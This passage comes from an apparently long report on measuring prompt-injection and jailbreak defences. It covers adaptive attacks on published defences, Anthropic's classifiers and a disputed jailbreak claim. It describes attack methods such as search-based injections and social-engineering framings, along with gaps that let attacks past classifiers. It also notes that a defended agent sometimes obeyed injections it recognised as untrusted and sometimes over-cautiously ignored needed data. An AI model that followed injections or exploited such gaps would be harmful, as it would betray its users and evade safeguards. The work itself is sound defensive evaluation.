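The researchers' mean depends on which configurations they include, and a few ineffective ones will lower it. Union coverage gives the attacker 36 tries per request, while the best configuration's rate allows only one. Some of the extra coverage might therefore come from repetition, as in the experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues. The paper does not compare union coverage with 36 tries at the best configuration.

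### Goals that a model sometimes meets without an attack

In some tests, the outcome the attacker wants can also happen without an attack. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injections hidden in long documents. The attacker wanted a high score for a research paper, a "qualified" verdict for a job applicant, a particular link in an email summary, or approval for a code change. The benchmark includes a no-attack condition, in which the model reads the same kind of document without an injection and the evaluator counts how often the model's output still meets the attacker's goal.

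Across eight models, these no-attack rates ranged from zero to 27%. They were generally highest for code review, because models approve some changes on their merits. GPT-4o approved 27% of changes both without an injection and with the simplest one, so that attack's 27% "success rate" is no evidence that the injection had any effect. The strongest hand-written attack reached 89%. Even a perfect defence could only reduce this to the no-attack rate of 27%, a 3.3-fold reduction. The email goal mostly avoids this problem, with no-attack rates between zero and 3%, because a model rarely includes the attacker's chosen link by accident.

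Jailbreak tests have the same weakness when their "harmful" requests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten requests about political activities, from the collection of 160, with the OpenAI policy they supposedly broke. Answering would have clearly violated the policy for one request, was borderline for seven, and was clearly acceptable for two. A defence that blocks acceptable requests lowers the measured success rate and makes the model less useful without making it safer.

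One apparent fix is to subtract the no-attack rate from the attack rates with and without the defence. For code review on Llama-3.1-8B, PromptLocate, a defence that finds and removes injected text, cut the attack rate from 94% to 47%, a twofold reduction. The no-attack rate was 13% with or without the defence. Subtracting it leaves 81% and 34%, a 2.4-fold reduction, but with only 100 documents the difference between 2 and 2.4 is well within the error.

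But a defence can change the no-attack rate too. When Liu and colleagues used a defence that adds an instruction to the prompt, the same model's approval rate for code changes with no injection rose from 13% to 29%, while the attack rate fell only from 94% to 93%. Subtracting the old no-attack rate from the new attack rate would count approvals caused by the defence as successes for the attacker, so an evaluator needs no-attack runs both with and without the defence.

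## Twelve published defences retested by attackers who adapt

A multiple calculated from two attack success rates can mislead if the attacks suit one system better than the other, even when the goals, attempt budget and judge are the same. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere showed how large this effect can be. They adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, which is close to the rate with no defence.

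The twelve defences work in four ways. Three change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three retrain the model on known attacks, and four add a separate filter. The other two, Data Sentinel and MELON, run a hidden check for signs that untrusted text has changed the model's behaviour.

Five months earlier, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that developers should test defences against adaptive attacks as well as existing ones. They too found that defences did worse than their developers had reported.

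### How the attackers searched

Nasr and colleagues used four families of search methods. Each one repeatedly proposes attacks, tests how well they work, and modifies the best ones.

- Gradient descent uses the model's internal calculations to pick small changes to the text, and the standard version takes 500 steps with 512 queries each.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own results, with 32 sessions of five tries for each test case.
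- Random search has a language model rewrite the most promising attacks so far, for up to 800 tries per case.
- People attacked in an online competition with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes.

The team chose the methods that seemed most likely to beat each defence, so no defence faced all four.

People were the strongest attackers. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attacked, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. That compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search, but the best individual who tried all 29 still succeeded in 75%. The search results below are therefore probably lower than a determined group of people could achieve.

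### What happened to the multiples

The team ran the search against eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks with simulated email, calendars, chat messages and travel bookings, some of which contain injections. They used 80 scenarios and also ran one of the benchmark's fixed attacks. They tested the same models without the defences, so a multiple can be calculated for both the search and the fixed attack.

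| Defence | Model | Fixed attack, without → with defence | Fold reduction | Search, without → with defence | Fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 28% | 1.1 | 100% → 99% | 1.0 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 21% | 1.4 | 100% → 95% | 1.1 |
| PIGuard (filter) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 0% | no successes | 100% → 71% | 1.4 |
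| MELON (hidden check) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 0% | no successes | 100% → 89% | 1.1 |
| MetaSecAlign (retraining) | Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 5% | 7 | 100% → 96% | 1.0 |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate on the same benchmark, which would be a 17-fold reduction from 35%. Its benefit almost disappeared under the search. The fixed attack never succeeded against PIGuard or MELON, but zero successes in 80 scenarios supports at most an eightfold reduction from 30%. PIGuard kept the largest benefit under the search, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

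The two prompting defences barely reduced attack success on Gemini, even against the fixed attack. Nasr and colleagues also mention a success rate as low as 1% for this type of defence, but that figure comes from using Spotlighting on a model already hardened with MetaSecAlign, where the rate was only 5% before Spotlighting was added. A reader who saw only the 1% would credit Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign's effect.

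On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, so a developer who relied on it could not have learned anything about the defences. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard, so the reductions were about 1.6-fold and 1.5-fold. The team expected more tries to raise the rates with defences too.

The competition produced some much larger multiples, but these are hard to trust. On one scenario, 11.1% of people's submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, compared with 0.4% when MELON was protecting it. That is a 28-fold reduction by attempts, but no reduction by goals, since people beat both versions. In another pair of challenges, the share of successful submissions rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when a filter, PromptGuard, was added. A filter is unlikely to make a model that much easier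 to attack, so the two challenges probably drew different mixtures of skilled and unskilled entrants, or some people kept resubmitting attacks that worked.

### Giving each system an equally strong attacker

The multiples collapse because the two systems never faced equally suitable attacks. People usually write the attacks in a fixed list to beat ordinary, undefended models. The defence's developers then design against similar attacks, and sometimes train on them, so the list is tuned to the baseline but not to the defended system. An old list may suit neither, as with GPT-5 Mini. In both cases, the ratio measures how well the defence handles that list, but an attacker can use other attacks.

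A fair comparison lets an attacker search separately for the best attack on each system, with the same budget:

fair fold reduction = highest rate found against the baseline ÷ highest rate found against the defended system

"Budget" here includes the number of tries, the computing power, the feedback that the attacker sees and what the attacker knows about the system.

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study of jailbreaks, shows how much this changes the result. The researchers built a layered defence around the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, with one classifier checking requests and another checking responses. They set it to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which is too strict for most products and favours the defender. An existing attack, which rewrites requests to make them persuasive, succeeded on 99% of clearly dangerous requests without the classifiers and on 0%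 with them.

They then built an attack that targets this kind of defence one component at a time. Its best version succeeded on 71% of the same requests. A weaker version, developed on a substitute system without access to the real one, succeeded on 33%.

| Attack on the undefended model | Attack on the layered defence | Rates | Fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing attack | Existing attack | 99% → 0% | no successes |
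| Existing attack | New attack, developed on a substitute | 99% → 33% | 3 |
| Existing attack | New attack, developed on the target | 99% → 71% | 1.4 |

Using the new attack to measure both success rates would also have been unfair, because it would have underestimated the defence. The new attack did worse than the existing one against the undefended model, since the parts that fool the classifiers interfere with the request itself. Both rates should be measured with attackers of equal strength, which often means using different attacks.

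The two attacks in this example had unequal budgets. Both made 40 rewrites of each request, but developing the new one also took about $1,000 of computing, or $30 for the version built on a substitute. The difference matters little here because the undefended rate was already 99%, and a bigger budget could hardly have raised it. If the undefended rate were 30%, the same difference could make a useful defence look worthless.

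The 71% also comes from the best of four versions, so a typical version would give a somewhat larger multiple. McKenzie and colleagues used the same general approach to find weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, and the models' developers fixed some of them.

### Reasoning about the user's task

Several developers now test their own defences against adaptive attackers. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) introduces a defence called RETA. Most defences look for text that resembles an attack, so an attacker can try to evade them by rewording it. RETA instead trains the model to check, before each action, whether the action follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot change. An attacking model generates the training examples and earns a reward for using new strategies, so that it does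 not keep repeating one that works.

The team tested RETA and seven other defences on AgentDojo with five fixed attacks and six adaptive ones. The table gives the average attack success rates against some of these defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Fold reduction | Adaptive attacks | Fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | – | 32.1% | – |
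| PIGuard | 3.3% | 10 | 33.8% | 0.9 |
| MELON | 3.9% | 8.6 | 20.8% | 1.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 1.9 | 16.3% | 2.0 |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 9.5 | 12.5% | 2.6 |
| RETA | 2.9% | 11 | 2.9% | 11 |

PIGuard's tenfold benefit disappears under adaptive attacks, which agrees with the earlier study. But Prompt Sandwiching keeps its twofold benefit, and RETA keeps nearly all of its elevenfold reduction in attack success rate.

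But these attackers were probably weaker than those of Nasr and colleagues, whose search succeeded in 75% to 100% of scenarios without any added defence, compared with an average of 32% here. The success rate against an undefended system is a useful check on an attacker's strength, although small models also fail at some of the attacker's tasks because they are not very capable.

An average over six attacks also includes some that a sensible attacker would drop. The attack that worked best against RETA was a genetic search, which builds new attacks from successful ones. It succeeded in 23 of 40 cases (57.5%) without a defence and 3 of 40 (7.5%) with RETA. That is a 7.7-fold reduction, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.5 to 24, assuming the two runs are independent samples.

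To make the test demanding, He and colleagues chose 40 cases in which the undefended model was already vulnerable. This choice also raises the baseline rate and therefore the multiple. On a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, RETA cut the average adaptive rate from 14.2% to 3.75%, a 3.8-fold reduction. With MetaSecAlign, the rate was 5.0%. Each average covers 240 attacks, so 9 succeeded against RETA and 12 against MetaSecAlign.

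In some of RETA's remaining failures, the model correctly described an instruction as untrusted and then carried it out anyway. In others, it was too cautious and ignored information in a document when it needed that information for the user's task.

### SecPO's roughly tenfold reduction

Chen, Peng and colleagues put their defence through a stronger test in *SecPO* (October 2026). They report that their training method cuts attack success rates 8.5-fold on one model and 10.1-fold on another, compared with MetaSecAlign, an earlier defence that some of the same researchers developed.

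MetaSecAlign learns from simple, fixed injections, while SecPO's training examples come from a search that makes 240 tries to find an injection that works on the current version of the model. SecPO also compares the new model's response with how the original model would have responded without the injection. Developers usually keep a retrained model similar to the original so that it remains useful, but the original tends to obey injections, so matching its response to an input that contains one would preserve the weakness.

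The tests used 1,024 ordinary text tasks and three automated attackers, none of which had supplied the training examples. Two were searches with up to 800 tries per task. The third was a model that the team trained separately against each system and then gave ten tries per task.

| Model | Attacker | MetaSecAlign | SecPO | Fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genetic search, 800 tries | 89.1% | 12.3% | 7.2 |
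| Llama 3.1 8B | Tree search, 800 tries | 84.6% | 12.2% | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained attacker, 10 tries | 95.1% | 7.0% | 14 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Genetic search, 800 tries | 93.7% | 13.3% | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Tree search, 800 tries | 90.1% | 12.5% | 7.2 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Trained attacker, 10 tries | 94.0% | 1.8% | 52 |

The published multiples compare attack success rates averaged over the three attackers. On Qwen, the trained attacker's very low rate pulls SecPO's average down to 9.2%, but an attacker who can choose would use a search instead. A stricter comparison divides the highest rate against MetaSecAlign by the highest rate against SecPO. This still gives a 7.7-fold reduction on Llama and a 7.1-fold reduction on Qwen, about nine-tenths and seven-tenths of the published multiples.

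The choice of baseline makes little difference, because these attackers succeed against MetaSecAlign almost as often as against a model with no defence. On Qwen, the highest attack success rate against the undefended model was 100%, and using that as the baseline would make the reduction 7.5-fold.

A fixed test would have missed most of this improvement. With six standard injections, the attack success rate against Llama was 1.8% under MetaSecAlign and 1.4% under SecPO, only a 1.3-fold reduction. Fixed tests can therefore overstate a new defence's benefit, but they can also understate it, especially when the older defence already stops almost every attack in the test.

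The benchmark counts an attack as successful if a particular word appears in the response, so "indicate" can count as a match for "cat". Chen and colleagues also required nine verdicts from three language models to agree that the attack had succeeded. They checked 1,024 responses by hand and found that this combined method made no errors, while the word rule alone produced 67 false successes. At that rate, false successes would have outnumbered real ones, given a true success rate of 1.8%.

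There is less evidence on agents. Chen and colleagues reused the 80 AgentDojo scenarios and the genetic search from *The Attacker Moves Second*. Attacks succeeded in 65 scenarios on the undefended Qwen model, 63 with MetaSecAlign and 7 with SecPO. The reduction from 63 to 7 is ninefold, but the approximate 95% interval is fourfold to 18-fold. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 9 scenarios in the same test, which is too close to 7 to say which system is safer.

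The average cost of a successful attack also rose, from $5.92 to $34.90. The higher figure is based on only seven successes, and neither figure includes money spent on failed attacks.

The attacks that still worked mostly resembled social engineering. They presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In 75 of the 140 successes the team examined from a larger benchmark of fixed attacks, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might notice nothing wrong. Attacks on that benchmark succeeded 12.3% of the time when the attacker's goal was close to the user's, compared with 7.6% overall.

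All of these attackers were programs. People did better than the automated search in the 2025 competition, so a similar competition against SecPO could well produce a higher attack success rate and a smaller multiple. Chen and colleagues do not consider prompt injection solved.

### Defences enforced by code outside the model

Progent and CaMeL protect an agent with rules in ordinary code, so they do not depend on the model resisting an attack. Progent checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. CaMeL goes further by separating the plan from the untrusted content, labelling each piece of data with its source and permitted recipients, and checking those labels before each action.

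Correct rules block a forbidden action completely, which is a stronger kind of claim than a low success rate because it does not depend on which attacks somebody happened to try. But the guarantee covers only what the rules cover, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* describes several gaps:

- An injection can make the agent write a misleading summary, which involves no forbidden action.
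- The labels are wrong from the start if a user pastes in an attacker's text as part of their own request.
- Some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted content, such as adding a meeting to a calendar if an email asks for one. The usual answer is to ask the user for approval, but an attacker can mislead the user too, and people get tired of approving things.
- Information can leak indirectly, for example through whether an action causes an error. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system.
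- An attacker may be able to do harm using only permitted actions.

These gaps limit any multiple that a developer can claim. Suppose the rules stop every attack they cover and do nothing about the rest. Then

fold reduction = 1 ÷ share of baseline successes that the rules do not cover

If the rules block all but 5% of the attacks that used to succeed, the attack success rate falls 20-fold. An attacker who knows the rules can choose to use only the attacks in that 5%, and for that attacker the success rate does not fall. A list of what the rules cover is therefore more informative than the multiple.

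Progent's developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, a fortyfold reduction, under fixed attacks. For adaptive attacks on the part of Progent that uses a language model to write and update the rules, they reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. In June 2026 LaunchSafe, a company that builds similar tools, repeated this kind of test with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. It ran each condition three times on three groups of AgentDojo tasks.

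| Tasks | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack messages | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email and calendar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The standard attack gives a sixfold reduction. Using the adaptive attack for the defended rate would give a tenfold reduction, which makes no sense as a measure of robustness because an adaptive attacker should not make the defence look better. The adaptive attack was weaker on the Slack tasks, and the researchers suspect that disguising the harmful action as routine also made the agent less likely to carry it out. Taking the more successful attack for each group of tasks gives an average defended rate of 4.8% and a 5.3-fold reduction.

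Even this multiple is not fair by the equal-strength rule. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template, with no search to improve it, so the defended rate may be too low. The undefended model faced only the standard attack, so the baseline rate may also be too low. The result is mildly encouraging, but LaunchSafe's researchers say it may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

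Progent also made the agent less useful. Under attack, the agent completed 27% of its tasks with Progent and 45% without it, and using Progent took about 15 times as many calls to the language model.

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their 2025 study of twelve defences because it fixes the agent's plan before any injection can affect it, so their attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They suggested testing such systems on tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. CaMeL is least able to complete those tasks, so an evaluator would need to report how many it completes along with the attack success rate.

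### The case for fixed tests

Developers have good reasons to keep using fixed attacks. Running one attack on each of the 80 AgentDojo scenarios takes 80 runs of the agent, whereas a search with 800 tries per scenario can take 64,000. Because of the expense, He and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on 40 cases, compared with 420 for fixed attacks. A developer can also rerun a fixed list after each change to see whether something has broken, whereas searches vary a good deal from one run to the next.

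The cost is falling, however. Chen and colleagues have released a version of the genetic search that covers all 80 scenarios for less than $200, even if every attack uses its full 800 tries. The price is no longer a serious obstacle for a company that sells an AI agent.

Defenders can also object that real attackers are seldom this strong. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how hard it was to beat. Their search used each filter's confidence score, and the people in the competition could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. Someone who sends a malicious email to a stranger's assistant sees far less. Many real attackers probably copy attacks they found online, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against them.

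Success often took little effort, which weakens this argument. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the typical successful search needed 14 tries with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. The automated attacker in *AutoDojo* (2026) has a small budget and learns only whether each attempt worked, yet it still beat the fixed-attack success rate for many defences. An attacker can also practise on their own copy of a product before attacking someone else's. McKenzie and colleagues developed an attack on a substitute system, and it succeeded 33% of the time against the target, which suggests that even practice on a different system helps.

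*AutoDojo* also found that defences held up best when the user's request specified exactly what the agent should do. Attack success rates rose sharply when the request let the agent's actions depend on content that an attacker could reach. A company whose agents do only narrow, well-specified tasks may therefore get more protection than an average over all tasks suggests.

A fixed test can still support a claim about known attacks. "Tenfold fewer successes against this published list" is accurate and useful to someone worried about copied attacks. Without "against this published list", the claim covers attackers in general, and the developer needs to search for attacks on both systems to support it.

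## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers: from 86% to 4.4%

In February 2025 Anthropic announced that new filters had cut the success rate of jailbreaks against its model Claude from 86% to 4.4%. This is a 20-fold reduction, or 1.3 orders of magnitude, on a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic also paid people to attack a prototype of the filters, and then challenged the public to beat them. The results of these contests can't be converted into a percentage comparable to 86% and 4.4%, because the contests measured something different.

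### How the classifiers work

Anthropic calls the filters Constitutional Classifiers because they are based on a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and permitted content. The list for the 86% test dealt with chemical weapons. It allows Claude to explain school chemistry or the properties of household cleaners, but not to help anyone obtain or produce restricted chemicals.

A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers for the categories on the list. Other software translates and paraphrases them, or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless text and trains two classifiers on the mixture. The input classifier reads the user's prompt, and the output classifier reads Claude's answer as it appears. After each fragment, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the software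 cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

When Anthropic's researchers left out the examples based on the permitted half of the list, the classifiers caught far fewer jailbreaks at the same rate of false alarms.

### What the 20-fold reduction measures

All the attacks in the automated test sought answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. The researchers combined jailbreak techniques from published work and their own testing, and kept only prompts that got a harmful answer from a model without safety training. Anthropic's announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers* mentions 10,000 such prompts and gives the 4.4% figure. The paper gives "less than 5%" for 5,681 prompts built with techniques not used in the classifiers' training.

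The baseline was the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with its ordinary safety training and no classifiers. It was usually deployed this way at the time, so the comparison describes a real change for users. But the prompts were well suited to attacking the baseline, because the researchers had kept only those that worked on an unrestricted model. The researchers did not search for new attacks on the finished system in this test, although some of the prompts were designed to get past classifiers.

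The test also counted an answer as blocked even if the output classifier stopped it after the user had seen the harmful part. In a separate check on 10,000 answers, this happened in 1.17% of attempts. If the same share applied to the main test, the attack success rate with the classifiers would be about 5.6% and the reduction about 15-fold.

The multiple would be smaller against other baselines. The researchers built three simpler filters by giving Claude written instructions to act as a classifier, and the trained classifiers were more robust than all three. If a simple filter let through 20% of the attacks, for example, the trained classifiers would improve on it only 4.5-fold. All of these baselines used Claude, so the test can't provide a multiple for a comparison with a rival company's model.

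The 28-fold reduction in the opening section comes from the same paper, but it was measured on prompts that people wrote while attacking the prototype. It is similar to the 20-fold reduction in the automated test, but the attack success rates were far lower both with and without the classifiers. The researchers think the baseline rate was only 14% because people had reworded the questions to get past the filters and changed their meaning in the process. An attack that no longer asks for anything harmful fails even against an undefended model.

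### What happened when people attacked

For the paid test, Anthropic invited 405 people and counted 183 as active. Each could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single reusable method for getting a model to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as an unrestricted model's answer. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None got answers to all ten questions, though nine got answers to more than six.

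The most successful reports tended to exploit the scoring instead of the filters. Some used a harmless version of the question, and others produced very long answers that gained points through their length. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so its success is weak evidence of how well a usable product would perform.

The public demonstration ran for a week in February 2025 and challenged entrants to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight for the first five days. Then four entrants did. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and another had come close, while the other two had used methods that were not general enough to count as universal.

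| | Automated test | Paid test | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Fixed prompts | 183 active people | 339 people |
| Effort | 5,681 held-out prompts | About 4,720 hours | About 3,700 hours, over 300,000 interactions |
| Success | A harmful answer to one question | One method that answers all ten | One method that answers all eight |
| Result with classifiers | 4.4% | None | One |
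| Result without classifiers | 86% | No comparable contest | No comparable contest |

One universal jailbreak can be expressed as one per 339 people, one per 300,000 interactions or one per 3,700 hours. None of these rates is more natural than the others, and none can be compared with 4.4%, which is based on answers to single questions. The automated test also accepted answers that covered a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted answer, whereas the paid test required half the score. The contest result can't be turned into a multiple because there was no contest on unprotected Claude to compare it with. An experienced jailbreaker would probably have won such a contest quickly, but nobody measured the time it would take.

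A 4.4% success rate, or about 250 successes in 5,681 attempts, also doesn't show whether a universal jailbreak exists. The successes could come from 25 universal jailbreaks that each worked on all ten questions, or they could be scattered across techniques, in which case there might be no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's researchers checked and found that no technique in their set worked on all ten.

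The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Entrants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally respond to an attack it had noticed. However, if even one person finds a universal jailbreak and publishes it, others can use it too.

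The researchers did turn the paid test into a much larger multiple, with a deliberately simple model of a project in which every step must succeed. They assumed a 95% chance of success per step with full help and 50% with partial help. Based on their best attacker, they assumed that the classifiers would let through full help 60% of the time and partial help otherwise. The average chance per step is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%, which is only 1.2 times lower than 95%. Over 50 steps, however, the gap compounds:

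(0.95 ÷ 0.77)⁵⁰ ≈ 36,000

The researchers' simulation gave a median of about 100,000. With ten steps, the same formula gives a factor of only eight. The result depends almost entirely on the number of steps and on the assumption that someone who fails at a step cannot ask again, so the researchers present it as an illustration, not an estimate.

### The 2026 successor

Further testing exposed attacks that worked because each classifier saw only part of the exchange, and an answer can look harmless when read without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) therefore introduced an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt.

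The final version works in two stages to save money. A probe, a classifier that uses the model's internal calculations and needs very little compute, checks every conversation. It passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block.

Anthropic replaced the success rate as its measure of robustness with the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that paid attackers found per thousand queries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Attackers found 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design and one in 198,000 queries against the final version. The rate fell from 0.0187 to 0.0051 per thousand queries, a 3.7-fold reduction.

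One discovery is very little evidence for a ratio. If the new system were no better than the old one, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 discoveries on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests. The classifiers may well have improved more than 3.7-fold, but the data are also consistent with no improvement.

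Nobody in the paid testing found a universal jailbreak against the final version. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a later paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI before publishing.

### The price in refusals and computing

Any classifier can block more attacks if its owner lowers the threshold, but it will also refuse more harmless requests. The prototype was robust partly because it refused so many requests.

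The 2025 classifiers behind the 4.4% figure raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, too few to distinguish from chance. It also applies only to a filter for chemical weapons. A version with the prototype's broader list, which included biological and nuclear weapons, refused about 1.74% of traffic.

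The 0.38-point figure is an average over all users, and a chemistry student or working chemist would have noticed the filters far more often. On 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations, Claude alone refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nearly doubling the total. On a set of very difficult chemistry questions, the classifiers wrongly flagged 26%.

The successor's costs are much lower, but by how much depends on the baseline.

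| Measure | Baseline | Before | After | Fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Figure published in 2025 | 0.38% | 0.05% | 7.6 |
| Refusals | Older design, in the 2026 paper | 0.073% | 0.05% | 1.5 |
| Refusals | Two-stage version without the probe | 0.036% | 0.05% | 0.7 |
| Relative computing cost | Exchange classifier | 150 | 3.5 | 43 |
| Relative computing cost | Older design, in the 2026 paper | 100 | 3.5 | 29 |

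Anthropic advertised the first row as an 87% drop in refusals. Compared with the older design in the 2026 paper, the drop is about 32%. The final version refuses more than the two-stage version without the probe, so a stricter threshold may explain part of its lower vulnerability rate. The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which used 50% more compute than the older design.

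Still, Anthropic estimates that the filters now add only roughly 1% to computing, and a 0.05% refusal rate means just 500 refusals per million requests. Whatever the right multiple is, these low figures remove most of the commercial argument against using such filters.

### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, and Fable 5 went to the public with extra classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. The cybersecurity filter has the same design as the 2026 classifiers, a probe followed by a larger classifier. When it blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

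Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes an automated attacker that tried to get Fable 5 to complete a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks. The attacker had up to 400 turns per run and could go back whenever the filter blocked it. It completed 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, both with their normal safeguards. That is an 11-fold or 15-fold reduction, depending on the baseline.

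This is a harder test than the fixed prompts of 2025, because the attacker could react to each block. But Anthropic had trained the classifier on attacks from its own automated attackers, so it may have been unusually well prepared for this one. An attacker who fails on Fable 5 could still try Opus 4.8, which completed 57% of the same tasks. Anthropic chose tasks that older models could usually do, so that failures would be due to the classifier rather than a lack of ability. The classifier's purpose, however, is to withhold the more dangerous skills that only the newer model has.

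In a public contest on Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards, people made about 100,000 attempts, with two successes on single tasks and no universal jailbreak. That success rate is about 0.002%, 2,500 times lower than the automated attacker's 5%. The automated attacker's rate counts tasks, each with hundreds of turns, while the contest rate counts attempts by people who could not rewind a conversation after a block.

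A smaller private contest on Fable 5 itself had no successes in 2,000 submissions. However, AISI found a jailbreak within a few hours that got answers to single cybersecurity questions. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several harmful steps in a row, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. These results were interim, as testing was still under way at release.

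### Who decides what counts as a jailbreak

Shortly after the launch, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced that Fable 5 had been "liberated", with screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) accepted that somebody had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks.

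Anthropic disputed that Pliny had jailbroken Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which does not switch off the separate classifiers. Anthropic added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources.

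Both sides could be right about the same screenshots, depending on how a jailbreak is defined. If it is any input that gets help the model is meant to refuse, overcoming a refusal counts, as long as the answer really came from Fable 5. If the input must also defeat the classifiers and produce dangerous help, none of the screenshots qualifies. Anthropic's launch document used a definition between these two, counting the completion of a single cybersecurity task as a "task-specific" jailbreak.

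The multiple depends on how a successful attack is defined. Suppose an old model is attacked 100 times and continues after a refusal 60 times, and 20 of those answers are dangerous. A new model also continues 60 times, but only one answer is dangerous. Counting every answer gives no reduction, while counting only dangerous answers gives a 20-fold reduction. A developer who counted every answer for the old model but only dangerous ones for the new model would get a 60-fold reduction.

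Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain dangerous content. Such a review can find only what the company's monitoring detects. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding. Since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, though not necessarily through jailbreaks. On Fable 5 it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, with a 1% false-positive rate. That rate is 20 times the refusal rate of the 2026 classifiers, but a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time and does not interrupt the user.

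A White House report on another alleged jailbreak led to a similar disagreement. IT experts had asked Fable 5 to help find and repair flaws in deliberately insecure code. The model refused one request but complied with another that was worded differently. In an article in *The Atlantic* quoted by Willison (2026), Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, called this "the model working as intended", because defenders need that kind of help. If a stricter filter blocked the second request too, some evaluators would count a blocked attack and others a wrongly refused request.

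Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July that a new Anthropic classifier blocked the technique behind recent US export controls "in over 99% of cases". If the technique had previously worked every time, its success rate fell more than 100-fold, five times the 2025 figure, but this applies to only one known technique.

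## Prompt injection rates in company reports: one attempt, many attempts and rival models

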